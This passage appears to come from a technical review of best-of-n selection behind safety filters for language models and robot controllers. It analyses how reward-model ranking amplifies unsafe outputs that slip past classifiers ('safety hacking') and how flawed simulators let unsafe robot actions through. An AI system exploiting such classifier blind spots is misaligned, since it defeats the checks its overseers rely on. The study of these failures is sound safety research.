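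The experiment varies the pressure from ranking but not the strictness of the filter. Llama Guard passed 83% of the answers to the calibration prompts, so roughly 200 answers in a pool of 256 survived. The researchers report one threshold for each filter and chose ShieldGemma's, 0.82, to pass nearly the same share. The results are therefore closest to the row of the earlier table in which the same filter leaves more survivors, and they don't show what would happen at p = 1%.

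The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, as Wachi and colleagues acknowledge. If it misses some of the same harmful answers as Llama Guard, the true rate of unsafe answers is higher than the measured one. Mistakes in the other direction could matter as much. If it wrongly labelled 3% of the safe answers that passed the filter as unsafe, for example, they would account for about a third of the 9.1% found with one draw. A reward model that scored those answers highly would then appear to increase the rate of unsafe answers when it hadn't. The reversal between Beaver and Skywork does show that the reward model determines how often answers labelled unsafe are selected, whether or not the labels are correct.

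### Limiting the ranking after the filter

To limit overoptimization of the reward model, Wachi and colleagues apply the pessimistic sampler from the section on mathematics problems only to candidates that pass the safety classifier. They call this constrained pessimistic sampling. The method first clips every proxy reward to a fixed range of width R to prevent extremely large scores. It then weights the candidates and picks one as before, and a smaller τ again means stronger selection.

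No weight can exceed 1 + R/τ. The weights average 1, so their average square is also at most 1 + R/τ, which means that their variance is at most R/τ. The change in the chance of an unsafe selection is the covariance between a survivor's weight and whether it is unsafe. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

P(unsafe) ≤ δ + √(R·δ(1 − δ)/τ).

The pool size N doesn't appear. The bound depends on how contaminated the survivors are and how strongly the sampler follows the reward.

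In the toy problem, the clipped range ran from 0 to 4. With τ = 1, the bound is very loose: it is 34%, but the simulated rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every pool size. The rate at 8,192 draws can fall below the 2.5% contamination because unsafe survivors have lower proxy rewards on average, and mild selection favours the group with the higher average until selection is strong enough to favour the group with the widest errors. The rate rose to 4.2% with τ = 0.1 and 15.2% with τ = 0.02.

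The sampler has no information about which survivors are unsafe, so it can't lower contamination by avoiding them. The theorem limits decreases in contamination as well as increases, and the sampler also weakens rankings that help, as it did with ArmoRM on mathematics problems. Skywork's ranking also favored acceptable answers, in this case safe ones. With 256 draws, the sampler returned an unsafe answer 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% when the program took the top-scoring survivor.

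Ranking a fixed number of survivors gives similar protection. The best of m survivors can be unsafe only if at least one of them is, and the probability of that is at most mδ. With 16 survivors and 2.5% contamination, the exact limit is 33%, whether finding them took 1,600 draws or 16,000. The quota rule therefore controls amplification without changing the ranking, if contamination stays the same as the filter gets stricter.

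### Safe answers that the filter rejects

A classifier can also reject safe answers, just as a time limit can reject correct programs. Filtered best-of-n then needs a larger candidate pool, and contamination can rise.

Raising the threshold b weakens the guarantee against rejecting safe answers. A safe answer has a true value of 1, so if it scores below b, its squared error exceeds (1 − b)². At most γ²/(1 − b)² of the draws can therefore be safe answers that the filter rejects. With γ = 0.05, raising b from 0.8 to 0.95 increases this limit from 6% to 100%, which rules nothing out, while the limit on unsafe passes among all draws falls only from 0.39% to 0.28%. Actual error rates may be much lower than these limits.

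*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) reports both kinds of error on 440 harmful instructions from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse such requests. Each instruction comes with 16 existing responses that people had labelled as refusing or complying, and refusals count as safe. At its default threshold, Llama Guard rejected 17% of the safe responses and passed 42% of the unsafe ones. Filtering therefore raised the share of safe responses only from 70% to 82%.

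The researchers then asked a language model whether each surviving response answered the prompt well, and ranked the survivors by the resulting helpfulness score. The top-ranked response was safe for 284 of the 440 instructions, or 65%, compared with 82% of all survivors. The comparison is rough because instructions with many survivors count for more in the 82%. The lower rate suggests the same amplification that Wachi and colleagues found with Beaver, in pools of only 16.

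Varying the filter's cut-off provides some of the evidence on strictness missing from the Llama Guard experiment with 256 draws. When the filter rejected only responses that Llama Guard considered at least 90% likely to be unsafe, the program chose a safe response for 226 instructions. The count rose steadily as the cut-off fell, reaching 313 at 20%, and was highest at 10%, the strictest cut-off tested. A stricter filter therefore helped here, but because the pool stayed at 16 responses, it also left the reward model fewer responses to rank. The results don't separate the benefit of cleaner survivors from the benefit of weaker selection, and they don't cover a pool that grows to make up for the stricter filter.

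### A shared risk budget

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh replace the threshold with a budget that the candidates share. The program compares each candidate with a standard refusal. Let Mᵢ be how much more helpful candidate i is than the refusal, and Δᵢ how much riskier. The program chooses probabilities qᵢ, which add up to 1, to

maximize Σ qᵢMᵢ, subject to Σ qᵢΔᵢ ≤ T,

and then returns a candidate at random with those probabilities. If no set of probabilities meets the budget T, it returns the refusal.

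Suppose one answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a risk of 0.1, another has a helpfulness of 3 and a risk of 0.4, and the limit is 0.2. A threshold at 0.2 rejects the more helpful answer and returns the other. With a budget of 0.2 for average risk, the program can return the more helpful answer a third of the time and the safer one otherwise, which raises average helpfulness from 1 to 1.67. It can therefore still return a borderline answer whose risk the classifier overestimates. However, one user in three receives an answer above the limit, because the budget applies only to average risk.

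| Rule, using the same Llama Guard scores | Safe selections out of 440 | Refusal quality (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Default threshold, then most helpful | 284 | 2.02 |
| Best threshold tested, then most helpful | 338 | not reported |
| Lowest risk, ignoring helpfulness | 436 | 1.99 |
| Shared budget of −2 | 419 | 2.11 |

A separate language model rated refusal quality, giving higher scores to refusals that gave a reason or offered a safe alternative. The budget is negative because it required the average risk to be lower than that of the standard refusal. According to Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, the 81 additional safe selections came from instructions where the strictest threshold had discarded safe responses and kept an unsafe one. For 55 of the 81, Llama Guard had given the discarded safe responses a 10% to 50% probability of being unsafe.

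This advantage is less certain than it appears from the table. The paper's text gives 338 for the best threshold, but its table of thresholds lists 392 for the same setting, which would reduce the gain from 81 to 27. The strictest threshold also assigned less probability to unsafe responses than the budget did, at 10.9% compared with 15.5%. The test does not support the claim that no threshold could match the budget, because the lowest cut-off tested was 10%. A lower one would leave only the responses that Llama Guard rates safest, and choosing the single safest response gave 436 safe selections, more than the budget did.

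The budget gives a designer finer control. Tightening it from −2 to −5 raised the number of safe selections to 436 and cut the probability of an unsafe response to 1.1%, while refusal quality fell to 2.01. On 100 everyday prompts, half of them on sensitive subjects such as medicine and law, the budget and the threshold produced answers of similar quality. The budget returned the standard refusal for 3 of the 100 prompts, while the threshold returned it for none.

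A budget is also vulnerable to false passes, because it relies on the same risk scores. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that if no risk score is wrong by more than some amount, tightening the budget by twice that amount keeps the true average risk within the original limit. The amount is doubled because each Δᵢ is a difference between two scores. But the guarantee depends on the largest error in the pool, which tends to grow with the number of candidates. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest one in a given direction averages 1.77 standard deviations among 16 candidates and 3.37 among 1,600, so the larger pool would need nearly twice the safety margin. The experiments used only 16 candidates.

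### A penalty in place of a threshold

Another alternative subtracts a penalty for risk from the reward and ranks every answer by the result. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use the score

reward − w × cost,

where a learned cost model estimates how harmful the answer is. Their contribution is a way to choose the weight w. The designer sets a limit on the average cost, and the method finds the smallest weight that meets it.

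The calculation starts from a policy that maximizes average reward minus η times the KL divergence in nats, while keeping average cost within the limit. For a given w, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp((reward − w × cost)/η) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Increasing w never raises this policy's average cost, because the average falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by η, which can't be negative. A simple search over w on a small set of calibration prompts can therefore find the value at which average cost meets the limit.

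In tests with two 3-billion-parameter language models, best-of-n met the limit at about the calculated weight. With a smaller weight its average cost was too high, and with a larger one it lost helpfulness unnecessarily. However, helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from a judge based on GPT-4o mini hardly changed as the weight varied. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of the two qualities had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models they used as the main measure. That is plausible, but the learned models may also share errors with the reward and cost models used for selection, in which case part of the measured improvement would not be real.

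Unlike a hard filter, a penalty can be outweighed by a high reward. At the weight of 0.6 that the method found for Llama, an answer whose cost is 3 points higher than a rival's is penalized 1.8 points more. If the reward model overrates the answer by more than that, the answer can still be selected, and a larger pool is more likely to contain an error that large. A limit on average cost also allows rare serious harm if the other answers are mild enough to offset it.

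The weight may need recalibration when the pool changes. The calculation fixes the strength of selection through η, but best-of-n selects more strongly as n grows, so a weight that meets the limit with 16 answers may not meet it with 1,600. A penalty also discards no answers, so the reward model and the cost model together rank the whole pool. With 1,600 draws, that ranking accounts for all 6.38 nats of KL divergence, whereas after a filter that passes 1%, the reward model's ranking accounts for only 1.84.

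## Robot actions filtered for predicted safety

A robot controller can use one simulator both to discard actions that look unsafe and to rank the rest. A single mistake about where an object will end up can then distort both the filtering and the ranking. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* (Khattar et al., 2026), the robot study mentioned in the first section, examines this arrangement by adding errors to an accurate simulator. Because the researchers chose the errors, they could rescore the selected actions with those errors removed.

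### One simulator for the filter and the ranking

The policy is π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each candidate is a short sequence of commands. At every decision, the program draws N candidates, simulates five control steps of each, and executes five steps of the one with the best predicted result before drawing again. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so the program makes up to 40 selections, and each one affects the situation at the next. N was 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75.

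The tasks come from the simulated benchmark in *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Khattar and colleagues used 60 cases from four suites, which involve grasping objects by a safe part, working with a simulated person, avoiding clutter on a table, and avoiding hands that hold objects. Each suite has five tasks at each of three levels, L0 to L2, and the policy was not trained on L2. They ran each case ten times for each verifier and value of N, so each overall rate comes from 600 episodes.

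The verifier gives each candidate two scores. The safety score starts at 0 and drops by 0.2 for each predicted violation, to a minimum of −1. The task score ranges from −1 to 1 and rewards approaching the right object, grasping it, lifting it and moving it to its goal. The main experiment ranks candidates by the average of the two scores, so a predicted violation lowers a candidate's score but does not filter it out.

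The researchers tested three simulator errors. Position noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 cm to each predicted object coordinate. In the other two, the simulated arm responds too weakly or too strongly to commands. The proxy reward is the score from the flawed simulator, and the "clean reward" is the same score from the accurate one. A "perfect verifier" selects by clean reward. Because the clean reward covers only the next five steps, the better gold measure is safe completion, in which the robot finishes the task without violating any constraint.

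### The overall result and the selected declines

Over all 60 cases and three errors, a larger pool helped slightly. Safe completion rose from 43.8% with one draw to 47.0% with 75.

| Selection | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One draw, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 draws, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| 75 draws, position noise | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| 75 draws, arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
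| 75 draws, arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, the flawed verifiers produced about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completion but only a fifth of its reduction in violations. A rate measured over 600 episodes has a standard error of up to two percentage points, so even the 3.2-point rise is uncertain.

Position noise left almost no benefit, which is unsurprising because the noise is as large as the progress being scored. The task score reaches its maximum when the gripper moves 8 cm closer to an object or the object moves 10 cm closer to its goal. With 75 draws, the selected actions had an average proxy reward of 0.190 and clean reward of 0.020.

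Khattar and colleagues also present groups in which safe completion fell, which they say they chose after seeing the results. In the L2 tasks with a simulated person, where the instructions are reworded, safe completion with the overly strong arm fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Each point comes from 50 episodes, so safe completion fell from 41 episodes to 35. Chance alone would produce a fall that large in roughly 8% of comparisons. The twelve combinations of suite and level, under three errors, allow 36 comparisons between these two pool sizes, so we would expect about three such falls even if there were no real effect.

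With 18 repetitions per case, the rate of safe completions in this group fell from 77% to 64%. If the 18 include the original ten, safe completions in the eight new repetitions fell from 28 of 40 to 23 of 40. This decline is similar, and the new data didn't influence the choice of group, but 40 episodes are too few to be conclusive. Clutter avoidance at L0, the other group with a large decline under the same error, showed a weaker pattern in the larger sample.

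Neither group clearly shows overoptimization, because average proxy reward also fell between N = 30 and N = 75. Extra candidates can't lower the winner's proxy reward at a single decision, but the average can fall because robots with different pool sizes end up in different situations.

Clutter avoidance at L0 under position noise better fits the definition of overoptimization. Between N = 30 and N = 75, average proxy reward rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while clean reward fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and the number of episodes completed safely fell from 16 to 10 out of 50. Under the same noise, the completion rate for handing over a soda can fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. In another task, placing a banana with the overly weak arm, violations rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50, although the robot always finished the task. The soda and banana figures come from only ten episodes at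 each value of N.

The evidence of decline is firmer for a learned verifier without a filter. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained verifiers on pairs of simulated robot actions with synthetic preference labels. With 500 pairs, choosing among 16 or more candidates gave a lower true return than executing one noisy action. The return was 530 rather than 755 for opening a drawer, and 375 rather than 878 for sliding a plate. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat the single action at every pool size tested.

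### Accepted and missed unsafe choices

Khattar and colleagues distinguish two ways of selecting an unsafe action. In one, an accepted unsafe choice, the verifier predicts the violation but the task score outweighs it. For example, if a new grasp adds 0.4 to the task score and its one predicted violation lowers the safety score by 0.2, the grasp beats a harmless movement that achieves nothing. (One sentence in the paper instead gives each violation a score of −1, which would make the grasp lose.) Even a perfect verifier can make accepted unsafe choices, because they result from how the task and safety scores are weighted.

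A missed unsafe choice is a false pass that gets selected: the verifier predicts no violation, but the action causes one in the accurate simulator. Wachi and colleagues call the same outcome in language models safety hacking.

Safety-first selection is filtered best-of-n: it discards every candidate with a predicted violation, which rules out accepted unsafe choices, and takes the survivor with the highest task score. The researchers applied this rule to saved decisions rather than running a robot with it. The decisions came from 400 episodes under position noise, covering the 40 cases at L0 and L1. These episodes had used weighted selection with 75 candidates, and the researchers varied N by considering only the first 5, 10, 30, 50 or all 75. Safety-first selection picked an unsafe action at 95 decisions when N was 5, rising to 161 when N was 75.

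### Decisions without a survivor

The two counts cover different sets of decisions. At N = 5, the filter rejected all five candidates at 268 decisions, which the analysis left out. The number of decisions with no surviving candidate fell to 68 at N = 10, 3 at N = 30 and zero at N = 50 and 75. The count of 161 therefore comes from a set that includes 268 decisions that could not contribute to the count of 95.

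Unsafe choices rose by 66. The 268 added decisions would account for the whole rise if 66 of them, or about a quarter, ended in an unsafe choice at N = 75. That rate would be very high compared with the overall rate of about 0.7%, which is 95 unsafe choices among the roughly 13,000 decisions that the 40 cases analysed here probably supplied. This estimate is scaled from the 20,035 saved decisions that the 60 cases supplied under position noise.

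But the added decisions are probably much harder than the rest, since the filter had already rejected five candidates at each. Suppose that 95% of candidates at such a decision are unsafe, and that the noisy filter passes 20% of unsafe candidates and 80% of safe ones. Then 83% of the survivors are unsafe. At an easy decision, where 2% of candidates are unsafe, only 0.5% of the survivors are. These percentages are invented, but they show how the added decisions could account for the whole rise.

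A study with an accurate filter gives this explanation some support. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, filtered π0.5's actions on related tasks with an exact copy of the simulator. Increasing the pool from 16 to 64 candidates reduced the number of decisions with no safe candidate by only a quarter. In Khattar and colleagues' data, going from 10 to 30 candidates left only 3 of the 68 decisions that had no candidate pass the filter. One possible reason for the difference is that position noise can make an unsafe candidate look safe, and each added candidate is another chance for this to happen. However, the noise may also have made the filter reject safe candidates in the smaller pools, and the two studies differ in their tasks and in how far ahead they simulate. The comparison therefore suggests that some of the candidates that newly passed were unsafe, but it can't show how many.

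Counting only the decisions that had a survivor among the first five candidates would remove the problem, and the saved data should allow it. Starting the comparison at N = 30 would nearly remove it, because only three decisions lacked a survivor at that size. Without such a count, the result shows that safety-first selection picked more false passes in total from larger pools, but not that a larger pool made the same decision more dangerous. Measuring the effect of the ranking itself would also require the false-pass rate for a survivor picked at random.

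Missed unsafe choices rose similarly under the other two errors, from 17 to 50 with the overly weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the overly strong one. These counts come from separate episodes with weighted selection, which always picks an action, so they leave out no decisions. But they still depend on the mix of decisions. If every candidate has a predicted violation, an unsafe pick counts as accepted, and a larger pool can turn it into a missed one by adding a candidate that looks safe. Across all 60 cases, the share of episodes with a violation was lower with 75 draws than with one under both errors, so an increase in missed choices doesn't imply an increase in unsafe behaviour.

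Safety also depends on what the robot does when no candidate passes the filter. Khattar and colleagues did not test whether stopping would be safe. Bolla examined 106 decisions at which all 16 candidates were unsafe. A brief pause resolved 42% of them, while drawing new candidates resolved 6%.

The experiment varies N but always requires zero predicted violations. That filter was fairly lenient, since even the hardest decisions had a survivor by N = 50, so a larger pool mainly meant more survivors to rank. In the running example, by contrast, the pool is large because only 1% of candidates pass. To study strictness, the researchers could require a predicted clearance of one, two or four centimetres and increase N to keep the number of survivors constant.

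### Selection rules without new information

Khattar and colleagues argue that no rule based on the verifier's predictions can filter out the unsafe choices the verifier misses. If weighted selection picks a candidate with no predicted violation, that candidate must have the highest task score among those that pass the hard filter. Safety-first selection would pick it too, so adding the filter doesn't change the choice. More generally, an unsafe action and a safe one can have identical predictions, and a rule that uses only those predictions can't separate them.

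This argument shows that such a rule can't identify every error, but the rule could still make errors rarer. Requiring some predicted clearance would reject unsafe actions that had only narrowly passed the verifier. If the position noise is independent across predictions, averaging 25 predictions of the same action would cut the noise's standard deviation from 10 cm to 2 cm. Averaging wouldn't correct a simulator that always overestimates the arm's strength.

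Soft best-of-n also uses only the verifier's scores, but it sometimes selects lower-scoring candidates. The researchers divided scores by their typical spread and tried four selection strengths, κ, with 75 draws. With the overly weak arm, κ = 16 raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. With the overly strong arm, κ = 8 raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and lowered violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. Under position noise, safe completion reached only 45.8% at best, with κ = 2. The weakest setting, κ = 0.5, lost most of the benefit of selection for the two arm errors.

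Both of the larger improvements exceed the 49.8% that the perfect verifier reached by always taking the top score. Sampling error could explain this, especially since the best of four settings was chosen on the same cases. Alternatively, five steps may be too few to judge an action, which would make always taking the top score too aggressive even with perfect predictions. Testing soft selection with the perfect verifier would help separate these explanations.

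The second remedy changes the weights of the safety and task scores. It adapts a method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026), which fits the weights of several scorers to a small sample with known gold rewards. Khattar and colleagues used clean rewards from saved decisions to fit one pair of weights for each error, then compared each pair with the original weights under soft selection at κ = 16.

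| Error | Safe completion, original weights | Safe completion, fitted weights | Violations, original weights | Violations, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 45.5% | 47.7% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Arm too weak | 54.2% | 48.8% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Arm too strong | 52.3% | 53.9% | 5.4% | 4.4% |

For the two arm errors, the researchers fitted the weights on 90 decisions from three cases and tested them on the other 57. Reweighting made both outcomes worse with the overly weak arm. Reweighting worked best on the L2 tasks with a simulated person, the group chosen for its decline, where it raised safe completions at N = 75 from 34 to 43 of 50 episodes. Under position noise, the fitted weight on safety was zero, so the program ignored predicted violations. Violations rose slightly, even though the researchers had fitted and tested the weights on the same 60 cases.

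The comparison also changes how strongly the program selects, as Khattar and colleagues acknowledge. With the overly weak arm, the original procedure multiplied each score by about 326 before converting it to a probability. The fitted procedure multiplied the safety score by about 109 and the task score by 86, so its selection was much softer. The worse results may come from the softer selection, the new balance between the scores, or both.

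### What an independent check would add

A second check with different errors could reject some unsafe actions that the simulator passed. If it detected 90% of unsafe actions, including 90% of those the simulator missed, it would catch about 145 of the 161 missed choices at N = 75. The program would then have to pick replacements, some of which could also be unsafe. Running the same simulator again would catch none of the 161 if it repeated its predictions.

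Additional checks help much less if they share errors. Wang and colleagues calculate this for a choice between a right and a wrong answer, with normally distributed scores. If each scorer is right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, ten scorers together are right 99.9% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten scorers together are right 91% of the time, and adding more cannot raise this above 92%.

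People can also share a verifier's errors. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on one author's preferences, then used comparisons of 100 pairs of proposed actions to decide how strongly the robot should follow it. The robot opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs when that author also made the comparisons. When the other author made them, it hardly used the scorer and succeeded in all 10. Correcting for pairs the first author couldn't tell apart also raised the 5 successes to 10, so a shared bias may be only part of the explanation.

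The designer should measure a check's error on the actions the program selects. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 robot verifiers, describes safety margins calibrated on cases with known outcomes, for example to cover 95% of the errors in a test sample. This coverage is guaranteed for later cases only if they come from the same distribution as the sample, and selecting cases by the verifier's own score breaks this condition. A margin that covers 95% of errors on random actions may therefore cover far fewer on the actions selected from pools of 75.

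The check must also be precise enough to compare actions in the same situation. In Bolla's experiment, a median error of about 3 mm in the object positions given to the simulator removed 70% of the filter's safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. The best learned safety model ranked a dangerous and a safe situation correctly 86% of the time. But when comparing a safe and an unsafe action in the same situation, the models that took the action into account were right only about 55 to 56% of the time. Such a model could warn the robot of danger but would help little in choosing among the 75 candidates.
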